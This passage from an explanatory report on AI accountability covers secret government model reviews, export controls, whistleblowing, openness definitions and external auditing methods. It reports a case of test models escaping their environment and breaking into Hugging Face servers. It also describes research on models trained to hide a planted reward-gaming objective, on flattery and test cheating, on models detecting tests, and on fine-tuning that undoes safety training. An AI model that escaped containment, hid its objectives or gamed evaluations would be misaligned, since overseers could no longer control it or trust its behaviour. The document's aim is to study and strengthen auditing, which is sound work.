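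The order also directs agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under this framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", organisations that the government helps to choose and that get the model early. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

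Officials finished the framework by early August and showed it to selected companies, but the White House had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. An unnamed official reportedly said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Some of the contents leaked, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either phrase.

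Much of Bovens's definition seems to fit this review. Developers submit a model, officials can examine it and ask about it, and the NSA director makes a judgment. Participation is formally voluntary, but a company might reasonably worry about the consequences of declining. In late June, OpenAI released new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, which the company called a short-term step. So a developer can be at least partly accountable to a government without being transparent to the public.

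But a government that reviews AI models also has to answer for how it reviews them, and secrecy does more damage there. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It also points out that there are no established criteria for selecting trusted partners. A company that isn't selected can't tell whether officials found a security problem or preferred a competitor.

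In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to release the framework. They wrote in a letter, first reported by Semafor, that the government has a "fundamental responsibility" to share how it reviews these models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview, which favours the big companies that have read the rules. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to move oversight to a civilian agency where it "can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

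Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the records in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives people a right to many government documents, and sued four agencies on September 1. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) alleges that neither Congress nor the public has seen the rules, and argues, "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify."

The government has a good argument for keeping its exact tests and thresholds secret. If it published them, a developer could train a model to score just below a threshold, and a hostile state could learn which abilities worry American officials most. The order already classifies the tests, and Protect Democracy isn't asking for them. It wants the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the criteria for granting access. Publishing the names might create some security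 risk, but it is hard to see how publishing the appeals process, if there is one, would help an attacker.

The group contrasts this secrecy with the response to an incident in July, when AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks OpenAI had published a 37-page report. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis of roughly 1,300 transcripts from the models. That is an impressive amount of disclosure, but OpenAI invited the researchers voluntarily.

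The framework was still unpublished on October 13, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*.

### The order that took two models offline

On June 12, ten days after the executive order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, even inside the United States. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm, and Protect Democracy alleges that it had 90 minutes to comply. The company said it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it shut both models off for everyone.

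The government didn't publish the letter, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted soon afterwards that the government hadn't publicly explained the reason or legal basis for it either. Such letters are usually private, but the Commerce Department had mostly used them to stop companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers.

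Reporters obtained copies of the letter, and their accounts differ in emphasis. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary but threatened criminal and civil penalties. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on Reuters reporting, says he cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. Both accounts can be right if the letter named a danger, as the law requires, without giving evidence for it.

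The evidence apparently concerned a jailbreak. Anthropic said officials had described one to it only verbally, and that the technique consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said this exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. An unnamed senior official blamed the company's response to problems with the release in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Without a published technical finding, outsiders can't tell which side was right about the danger.

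The legal basis was not obvious either. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on a law about emerging technologies and a regulation about foreign military intelligence. The law firm notes that Commerce had long told companies that remote access to software was not an export. On June 18, members of Congress asked the department for its legal authority, factual basis and technical evaluation in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada also sued.

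Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted all the controls on June 30. This time Lutnick gave some public explanation. He posted that the department had evaluated the remaining risk of diversion and, as Fortune (2026) reports, had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Citing another letter, DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks. The public therefore learned something about how the dispute ended but very little about what had justified the order.

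Bovens distinguishes accountability from control. A government controls a company if it can direct what the company does, which it can do with a direct order. Accountability also requires that the company have a chance to explain itself. The June 12 letter imposed the consequence first, on evidence that Anthropic says the government had given it only verbally, and most of the explaining came over the next two weeks. An emergency can justify acting first, but officials can still publish their reasons afterwards, with the dangerous details removed, so that Congress and the courts can judge whether there was an emergency.

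Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a statute sets a fair and transparent process. It clearly had an interest in saying so that day, but the standard is sensible, and it matches the chain the Commerce Department's own agency described two years earlier, in which independent evaluation comes before consequences.

### What employees can tell a forum

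Regulators and courts can only ask about what they have some reason to suspect. An employee may know that a manager shortened a test or ignored a warning, and can tell them which documents to request. Employees are therefore especially valuable when a company reveals little, but by reporting it they risk losing their salaries and often their next reference. Whistleblower protection is meant to reduce that risk by forbidding retaliation against people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing.

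Who can safely report a problem, and to whom, depends on the details of the law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, protects employees whose work concerns the most serious safety risks when they report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the act, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The list doesn't include journalists or private evaluators such as METR, even though an evaluator may be the outsider best able to understand the problem.

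A dispute at OpenAI shows why this matters. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job.

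A developer needs to protect its unreleased models, security arrangements and customers' data, and even a well-intentioned disclosure by an employee can be unsafe. But an outside evaluator depends on staff to tell it where to look. If the company alone decides which conversations were improper, it can punish a useful warning as a breach of confidentiality, even without meaning to.

The public can't settle the matter from the two statements. Someone independent would have to read the policies, the messages and the investigation, and ask whether OpenAI had treated similar but less awkward disclosures the same way. A court could do that if the researchers sued. Meanwhile, their former colleagues have to guess what they are allowed to disclose. The three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen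 even if OpenAI had good grounds for firing them.

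## What releasing code, data and weights shows

Openness here means that a developer has released a set of files and given permission to use them. Outsiders can study these files without a whistleblower or a regulator. What they can learn depends on which files the developer released and what the licence allows.

### Bostrom's kinds of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Each is a matter of degree. He noted that even the most open laboratories of the time could have gone further by installing webcams and microphones so that outsiders could follow management meetings.

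Bostrom judged these kinds of openness separately because they have different effects. He thought openness about safety techniques was "unambiguously good" if it didn't reveal too much else. He also welcomed openness about goals and governance, since rivals who trust each other feel less pressure to skimp on safety. Openness about capabilities would help society prepare for advanced AI, but might also intensify the race to build it. He worried most about publishing code and science, which spreads the benefits and lets outsiders work on safety, but also keeps competitors close behind the leading developer and makes it harder for that developer to slow down. A developer could publish freely now and stop when the technology becomes dangerous, but then nobody could rely on its promise to share the benefits.

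Bostrom's list has no separate entry for weights, though most open releases now consist mainly of them. A company could also be open about its goals and governance, in Bostrom's sense, without releasing any part of its model.

### A description of the data, or the data?

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Under the definition, anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. People can exercise these freedoms only if they have the system in a form they can work on, so the developer must release three things:

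- **Data information:** enough detail about the training data "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The developer must describe all the data, including any it can't share, and explain where it came from and how it selected, labelled and filtered it. It must also list all the public data and all the data that others can get from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to find them.
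- **Code:** the complete source code for processing the data and for training and running the system, under an approved open-source licence.
- **Parameters:** the weights and other settings, under approved terms. The definition mentions copies saved during training as something a developer might include.

The list doesn't include test results, a model card or an account of who decided to release the model. A developer could therefore fully meet the definition without answering most of the transparency index's questions about risk.

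The dispute is about the first item, which accepts a description of the data in place of the data itself. Critics objected to this rule before the final version appeared, as Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* reported. An article from All Things Open defends the rule, arguing that a duty to publish datasets could force developers to break copyright law, restrict open-source AI to smaller datasets, and rule out any open-source model trained on private medical records. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* adds that a stricter rule would limit open-source AI to a tiny niche, and that other organisations can still demand more.

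Kalra (2025) argues in *Weighting Openness Criteria Across Different AI Domains* that outsiders can fully understand, audit and reproduce a model only if they have the data as well as the code, weights and methods. Without the data, researchers can't verify a model's performance and artists can't find out whether it was trained on their work.

The defenders are right that a strict rule would exclude some valuable models, such as a cancer model trained on hospital records, however much else its developers published. But a company's description of its data can be wrong. The definition's own test is also expensive to apply, because someone would have to build a second system and then argue about whether it was equivalent enough. Still, The Decoder reports that Meta's Llama models fail the definition, and cites Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla, who said its data requirement goes well beyond what most AI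 companies offer.

### Three classes of release

*The Model Openness Framework*, by Matt White of the Linux Foundation and colleagues, sorts releases into classes. It lists 17 components, a few of them optional, and distinguishes completeness from openness, though the word "open" is used for both. A release is complete if it includes all the components, and a component is open if its licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it.

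| Class | What the developer releases | What others can then do |
|---|---|---|
| III. Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, test results, model card, description of the data | Use and modify the model, or build a product on it |
| II. Open Tooling | All of Class III, plus code for training, running and testing the model, test data and supporting tools | Study the training process and check the developer's test scores |
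| I. Open Science | All of Class II, plus a detailed research paper, the datasets, the code that prepared them and copies of the weights from during training | Audit the development from end to end and build a similar model |

The uses in the right-hand column come from *MOT* (Le Hors, 2026), a talk by one of the framework's creators. A release qualifies for a class only if it includes every required component under an open licence. If the licence for the final weights forbids certain uses, the release doesn't qualify even for Class III.

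The Open Source AI Definition falls between the framework's top two classes. It requires the code that prepared the data, which the framework includes only in Class I, but it doesn't require the datasets. It also omits the test results that the framework includes in every class.

The framework is harder to use than it looks in the table. One of the framework's co-authors concedes in slides for SciLifeLab (2025), a Swedish research centre, that developers have to find a suitable licence for each component and that most users don't understand the licences' implications.

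### What a stranger can find out

| Released item | Questions a stranger can now answer | Questions that remain closed |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | How did the developer process the data and adjust the weights? Does the method match the published description? | What did the model learn? Did the developer run this version of the code? |
| Training data | Does the data include a particular book, test or home address? Which languages and sources dominate? | Did a given passage cause a given answer? Did the developer have the right to use it? |
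| Final weights | How does the model respond to any input, without the company's filters? What can it do after further training? | What did it learn from? How does the company's own service behave? |
| Intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training) | At what stage did an ability or a bias appear? | Why did the developer choose that course? What did it try and abandon? |
| Licence | May I use, test, change and share the other items? | Everything about how the developer made the model |

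Answering several of these questions requires two of these items together. For example, a researcher could search the training data and find that a false claim about vaccines appears 4,000 times, then use the weights to run the model and find that it repeats the claim. Intermediate checkpoints could show whether the model began repeating it during pre-training or only after fine-tuning, a stage the developer controls more closely.

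The licence is the easiest item to overlook. White and colleagues cite a finding that about 65% of models and 72% of datasets on the Hugging Face platform had no licence, so people could download them but couldn't be sure what they were allowed to do with them. Some licences forbid using a model's outputs to train another model. Even standard open-source licences, written for software, may fit weights badly because weights are closer to data. White and colleagues call this an untested legal grey area.

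### Two fully open models

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute in the United States, has released about as much as any developer. For OLMo 3, its 2025 family of language models, it published the weights, the intermediate checkpoints, the code, the training logs and the data for every stage (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). The data include the roughly six trillion tokens prepared for pre-training and the pool of nine trillion from which the team drew them, so outsiders can study what the team left out as well as what it chose.

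The team also reported that training the 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip per hour. That figure doesn't include earlier research.

The model is competitive for its size despite this openness. The updated version scored 78.1% on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, while Qwen 3, an open-weight model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 70.9%. Qwen 3 did better on a set of difficult science questions, by 67.3% to 57.5%. Ettinger and colleagues say they used about a sixth as many training tokens as Alibaba, which suggests that developers can find enough data they can release to train a competitive model at this size. But Kimi K3 has nearly ninety times as many weights, and nobody has released a model of that size with all its data.

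The Swiss Apertus project also aimed for full release, but put more emphasis on having the right to use its training data. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they trained only on openly available data and filtered out personal information and material without a suitable licence. They published scripts for reconstructing the training data, so a website owner who had asked AI companies not to crawl their site can check how the project applied that request.

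### Was the test question in the training data?

Suppose a model correctly answers this question from a school mathematics test: "Priya picks 4 of her 10 kites to fly. How many different sets can she pick?" The answer is 210. As in Marcus's example, the model may have worked out the answer or memorized it from its training data.

A researcher who has only the weights can test indirectly whether a question was in the training data. She can type "Priya picks 4 of her 10" and see whether the model continues with "kites to fly". Few people would guess kites, so an exact continuation would be strong evidence that the question was in the data. She can also compare the probability the model assigns to the original wording with the probability it assigns to invented versions, such as one in which Omar picks 4 of his 10 scarves. If the original is thousands of times more probable, it was probably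 in the data. Finally, she can change the numbers. A model that answers 210 for the original but doesn't answer 792 when Priya picks 5 of 12 kites may have memorized the first answer.

These tests can show that a model has memorized the question, but a negative result doesn't rule out that the question was in its training data. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained Apertus with a method that leaves some tokens out when scoring the model's predictions, which makes long passages hard to memorize. They found that it suppressed word-for-word recall even of passages that appeared 128 times in training. Apertus might well fail to complete the researcher's question even if the question had been in its data. Even from a clear positive result, she couldn't tell where the question came from, how many copies there were, or whether the answer was printed beside it.

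With the data, she can search for the question. Reading trillions of tokens for each query would take far too long, so *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses an index that lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the words that follow it. To find a phrase, a computer looks in the middle of the list, works out which half the phrase must be in, and repeats the step on that half. About 42 steps would be enough to search the 4.6 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 2, one of the institute's earlier models.

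The public version of the tool starts from a model's answer instead of a test question. It proceeds in this order:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps about one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer, favouring long and unusual ones.
3. It retrieves up to ten training documents for each stretch and merges any overlaps.
4. It ranks the documents by how relevant they are to the whole conversation.

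Liu and colleagues timed the retrieval on 98 conversations. It took about 4.5 seconds per answer, with answers averaging 458 tokens. The retrieved documents were often only loosely relevant; an AI judge gave the top-ranked document an average score of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

If the researcher finds the kite question in the index, she knows it was in the data. She can then open the document to see whether it gives the answer, count the copies and identify the stage of training that used it. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, because the data might contain the reworded version about Omar and his scarves, which the search could miss. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this problem on code by renaming the variables. Each new name broke up the matching text, and on passages longer than 15 tokens OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival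 method at ranking the true source first.

A match also doesn't prove that the model relied on the matching text. When OLMo correctly solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, the tool found one line of its working, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, in the data from the last stage of training. This shows that the model was trained on that calculation, but not that it was trained on the competition problem. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of an answer, or as evidence that the answer is true.

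Hidden overlap between training and test data can mislead researchers as well as customers. Ettinger and colleagues point out that when a model's earlier training data contains the test, rewarding it for arbitrary answers can raise its score as much as rewarding it for correct ones. A researcher who had only the weights might credit a new training method for an improvement it did not cause. The OLMo team therefore released a version of its reward-training data that excludes overlaps with the earlier stages.

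All of this assumes that the published data are the data the developer used. An outsider could test that by training the whole model again, but this would cost $2.75 million, which few people can afford. It would be cheaper to start from one checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, then train it briefly on the published data and see whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. The two probably wouldn't match exactly, because small differences between machines add up, but a large gap would need an explanation.

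### How often the label outruns the release

Few developers release nearly this much. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) examined 40 influential language models from 2019 to 2023. Roughly half the developers released their models' weights, but most withheld their training data, and most also withheld the code and data for their safety tests.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, surveyed more than 45 systems and rated each as open, partial or closed on 14 aspects of openness. They found that many supposedly open-source systems were open-weight at best, and they called claiming more openness than a release provides "open-washing". The best-known case may be Llama 2, which Meta promoted as open source in 2023. OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026) concludes that it was never open source. Developers have a legal reason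 to want the label, because the EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from documentation duties.

The survey grew into the European Open Source AI Index. In their launch article, its founders, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), treat openness as a matter of degree with many parts, much like press freedom. The index's August 27, 2026 version has 123 entries and 12 criteria. Five criteria cover whether people can obtain the training code and the data and weights of both the base model and the finished one. Six cover documentation, such as a model card and a peer-reviewed paper, and one covers licences.

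The list appears to run from most to least open. YuLan-Mini, from a Chinese university, comes first, followed by Apertus, BLOOMZ and OLMo. The models that most people have heard of are much further down:

| Entry | Developer | Position out of 123 |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 2 |
| OLMo | Allen Institute for AI | 4 |
| GPT OSS | OpenAI | 61 |
| Granite | IBM | 71 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 74 |
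| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 82 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | 86 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral AI | 96 |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 118 |
| Grok 2 | xAI | 122 |

IBM's position in the European index is surprising because an earlier Granite model ranked first in the transparency index. But the European index mostly rewards material that anyone can download or read in full, and private access for auditors doesn't provide that.

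Openness measures also give conflicting results. BLOOMZ ranks third in the European index, but White and colleagues do not consider BLOOM, the model it is based on, to be open, because its licence restricts its use. A third measure, by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025), ranked OLMo first with 89 points and gave one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models 67.

Even a good mark for data in the European index may mean less than it seems to, because the index accepts any one of four disclosures. *Assessing data transparency* (Blankvoort, 2026), a guide on the index's site, lists these as the sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method or the full dataset. A photographer who wants to know whether a company used her website may need only the list of sources, but a researcher looking for the kite question needs the dataset. Kalra, writing on the same site, insists on the data itself, which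 is a stricter standard than the index uses for scoring.

The last entry is Lumo, an AI assistant from the European privacy company Proton, which advertised its code as "fully open source". Dingemanse (2025) called it the least open "open" assistant the index had added. Proton replied that Lumo isn't a model and that it uses open models made by others, including one from the OLMo family. Dingemanse answered that Proton had published the code only for its phone and web apps. It hadn't published the system prompt or the method for deciding which model handles each question. Proton is right that a service fits awkwardly in an index of models, but its customers still couldn't inspect the parts that produced their answers.

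Many users don't mind such gaps. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run models on their own computers, and found that members judge openness by what they can do with a release, above all with its weights. It argues that partly open releases still help people build things, and that critics who look only at definitions miss this. That is a good reason to welcome open weights, but being able to build with a model doesn't help someone who reads "open source" on a product page and assumes that independent experts have been able to examine the training data.

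### Why developers withhold data

Copyright is the strongest reason developers have to withhold data. A country's law may let a company train on a novel but not republish it, and posting a dataset that contains the novel republishes it. Developers can instead publish instructions for rebuilding the dataset, as Apertus did with its scripts, although the rebuilt version may have gaps if some sources have disappeared. A list of sources would be enough for many authors to check whether their work was used. The risk that they might then sue explains some of the developers' reluctance but doesn't justify it. Publishing a dataset doesn't make it lawful, and Blankvoort warns that datasets with open licences often still contain copyrighted material.

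Privacy concerns are harder to address with a list. Web pages contain names, addresses and medical details, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their search tool could make such material easier to find. Developers can filter out personal information before training, as Apertus's developers did, and this protects people whether or not the data become public. But filters miss some of it, and publishing a hospital's complete patient records would be unacceptable however much they were filtered. For data like these, developers should probably release a detailed description at most.

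Companies also withhold training data because of competition, as Google did with its training figures, since finding a good mixture of sources takes many expensive experiments. Neither the Allen Institute nor the Swiss universities depend on selling a better model than their rivals, so their example doesn't prove that OpenAI could do the same and stay in business.

Some companies can profit from giving data away, though. Bostrom noted that a firm may gain from sharing an idea if it owns something that the idea makes more valuable, as when a software company gives away a program and sells technical support for it. NVIDIA, which released training datasets along with its Nemotron models, sells the chips that people use to train and run models. A company that mainly sells access to its model doesn't gain in this way, so it is likely to keep its data private unless customers demand the data or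 the law requires its release.

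## What external auditability requires

An AI company is externally auditable when an outside party can get enough evidence to confirm or refute specific claims about its models and conduct. The company can provide this evidence without making it public, for example by letting an auditor check its training data without publishing it. External auditability requires a specific claim, a standard for judging it, an outside party to check it, enough access, and freedom to report the result.

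An external auditor needs a specific claim to check and a standard to check it against. Suppose a developer says it trained its chatbot on no private customer messages. The auditor needs to know which model the company means, and whether the claim covers fine-tuning as well as pre-training. A statement like "We take privacy seriously" is too vague to check. The standard has to define "private" before the audit starts, because if the company removed the names from customer messages and then trained on them, the claim would be true under some definitions and false under others. The standard could come from a law, an industry body or the company's own policy.

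The auditor must be independent enough of the company to report bad news. She needs enough access to the data that she could discover if the company's claim were false. Twenty files chosen by the company are not enough, because a dishonest company would choose clean ones. She must also be free to publish her conclusion. If a confidentiality agreement covers the conclusion as well as the messages, the company's customers never find out whether it told the truth.

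Few developers meet all these conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators typically work under confidential, ad hoc contracts, and that developers can strongly influence what the evaluators examine, when they do it and what they publish.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

Brundage and colleagues distinguish audits from evaluation and verification, although people often call any outside test an audit. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, so that others can trust that the organisation's statements are accurate or that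 it meets a standard.

A laboratory that gives a model 50 hacking tasks and finds that it solves 30 has evaluated the model. If the laboratory reran the tasks to check a score the company had already published, it has verified a claim. An auditor would also ask whether the company tested the version it released, whether it discarded any unfavorable runs, and whether its own rules allowed a launch with that score.

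Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" only for third-party work done with deep and secure access to non-public information. They focus mainly on closed models and say that only part of their framework applies to open-weight models, whose weights auditors can examine without permission.

### What each kind of access can test

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes types of access by how much of the model and its history an auditor can examine.

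Black-box access lets an auditor send the model inputs and read its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this access, because it provides concrete evidence about how the system behaves in practice. A policy document cannot provide this evidence. Black-box tests suit claims about behaviour, such as a claim that a chatbot refuses to write threatening letters or answers medical questions as accurately in Polish as in English.

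Black-box tests also have serious limits. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they may miss a failure that nobody thought to look for. They can't test the model separately from the filters around it unless the company switches the filters off. And a company that knows the tests in advance can train its model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

White-box access lets auditors inspect a model's weights and internal computations and fine-tune it. They can calculate which changes to an input would make a harmful answer more likely, which is usually more efficient than guessing. Fine-tuning can reveal whether a model that refuses a dangerous task is still able to do it. This matters for checking claims that a model cannot do something, because a refusal doesn't show that it lacks the ability. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning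 on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

They also give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model flatters users by changing its answers to suit their politics. With black-box access, she can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal and compare the answers. White-box access also lets her check whether the model's internal activity differs between the two. If no classifier could use that activity to tell the two users apart, she would have stronger evidence that the model treats them alike. Methods for reading a model's internals are still imperfect, so this check is difficult in practice.

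Between these two is grey-box access, which gives auditors some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next token.

Auditors also need access to the training data, code, documentation, internal test results and details of how the company deploys the model, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets, for example, found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. This is the only kind of access that helps auditors check most claims about a company's conduct. Casper and colleagues add that technical help from the developer's staff is also useful.

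| Claim | Access that can test it | What could still mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot refuses to help with fraud | Black-box | A rare failure, or a phrasing nobody tried |
| The model has no ability to design malware | White-box, including fine-tuning | A weak attempt to bring the ability out |
| The training data contained no customer messages | Training data and the code that prepared it | An incomplete copy of the data |
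| The safety team approved the launch after seeing the test results | Records and interviews with staff | Missing records, or staff afraid to talk |
| The company has no stronger model in internal use | Records of computing power, plus interviews | A training run left out of the records |

Auditors can have this much access without taking a copy of the model, which reduces the risk of the leaks that companies worry about. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis through the company's servers without being able to copy the weights, or hosting them in a secure room on the company's premises. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. With either kind of access, a few outsiders could test a closed model almost as thoroughly as anyone can test an open-weight one, if the company lets them in.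 If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw a negative conclusion, as auditors in other fields do.

### What 10,000 clean tests prove

Suppose an auditor with black-box access sends a model 10,000 requests and gets no harmful answers. How often could the model still fail?

Let *p* be the true chance that a request produces a harmful answer. If the requests are independent, the chance that *n* of them all come back clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

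(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

For 10,000 clean trials, the bound is 3 in 10,000. A service with that failure rate would produce 300,000 harmful answers in a billion requests. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. To bring the bound down to one failure in a billion requests, the auditor would need three billion clean trials.

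Even this assumes that the test requests resemble a random sample of real use, and they often don't. Real users hold long conversations, write in many languages and connect the model to other software. Some try to make the model fail, and once one finds a phrasing that works, thousands of others can copy it. The model may also behave differently if it detects a test. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists March 2026 research on measuring how easily its automated audits can be told apart from real use. Casper and colleagues conclude that no finite number of black-box queries can guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions.

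Auditors can find failures sooner by concentrating on likely weak points, but they can then no longer use a clean result to bound the failure rate in ordinary use.

### A model with a planted objective

When an audit finds nothing, the model may be safe or the auditors may have missed something. Researchers can measure how often auditors miss things by planting a fault in a model and asking people who don't know what the fault is to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment of this kind in March 2025.

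They chose a fault based on a real weakness in how developers train chatbots. Developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score a chatbot's answers in place of human raters. If the reward model has odd tastes, the chatbot may learn to satisfy those tastes at its users' expense. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how Marks's team made this the model's objective:

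1. They trained the model on invented documents describing about 50 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that end with a film recommendation.
2. They trained it to act on most of these biases, but held five back to see whether it would also act on biases it had only read about.
3. They trained it to hide the objective from anyone who asked.

One of the invented biases was that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit to flaws caused by training, so concealing such flaws served the model's objective of getting high scores.

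*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that four teams of people then investigated the model, and three found the objective. This is encouraging, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often auditors would succeed in general.

Later work on the same model suggests that the training data was very valuable. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) gave AI agents the same task and found that tools for interpreting the model's internals and a tool for searching training documents by meaning were key to solving it. Finding many documents about reward models' supposed preferences gives an auditor a very good clue, but only someone with access to the data can search for them.

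Marks's team also got some clues from the model's outputs alone. When they made the model write the user's next message instead of its own, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the biases. When they had it continue a passage about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% did. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built a replica of the model from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3, and both methods essentially failed once they had trained it to hide its objective. They did find a pattern of internal activity that appeared when the replica was exploiting a bias, but they didn't ask auditors to investigate the replica, so they couldn't say whether the pattern would have led anyone to its objective.

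### Can AI agents do the auditing?

AI agents can repeat the same test audit hundreds of times from the same starting point, whereas human auditors are scarce and can't repeat one once they know the answer. In Anthropic's July 2025 test, a single agent found the objective planted in a model in 13% of runs, and it tended to fixate on its first idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The agent might do worse on an unfamiliar test, because the researchers had used this one while developing the agent.

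AuditBench is a much broader test. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, made-up citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in all, by teaching it through either example conversations or documents describing it, and then using one of two kinds of training to resist confessing. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

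With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the target model then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. White-box tools did less well overall, because they helped with some models but made the agent slightly worse on those with the stronger concealment training. One tool, which adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models began admitting to faults they didn't have.

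The experiment weakens the idea that auditors will automatically do better with white-box access, but it is limited evidence against Casper and colleagues, who expected such access to allow much more scrutiny. The agent often failed to use good evidence. On one model that cheated on programming tests, a white-box tool pointed to features connected with competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about coding. A better auditor might have followed the clue. The experiment also tested only whether the agent could identify a behaviour, a task that suits black-box methods fairly well, and didn't cover claims about training data or company decisions.

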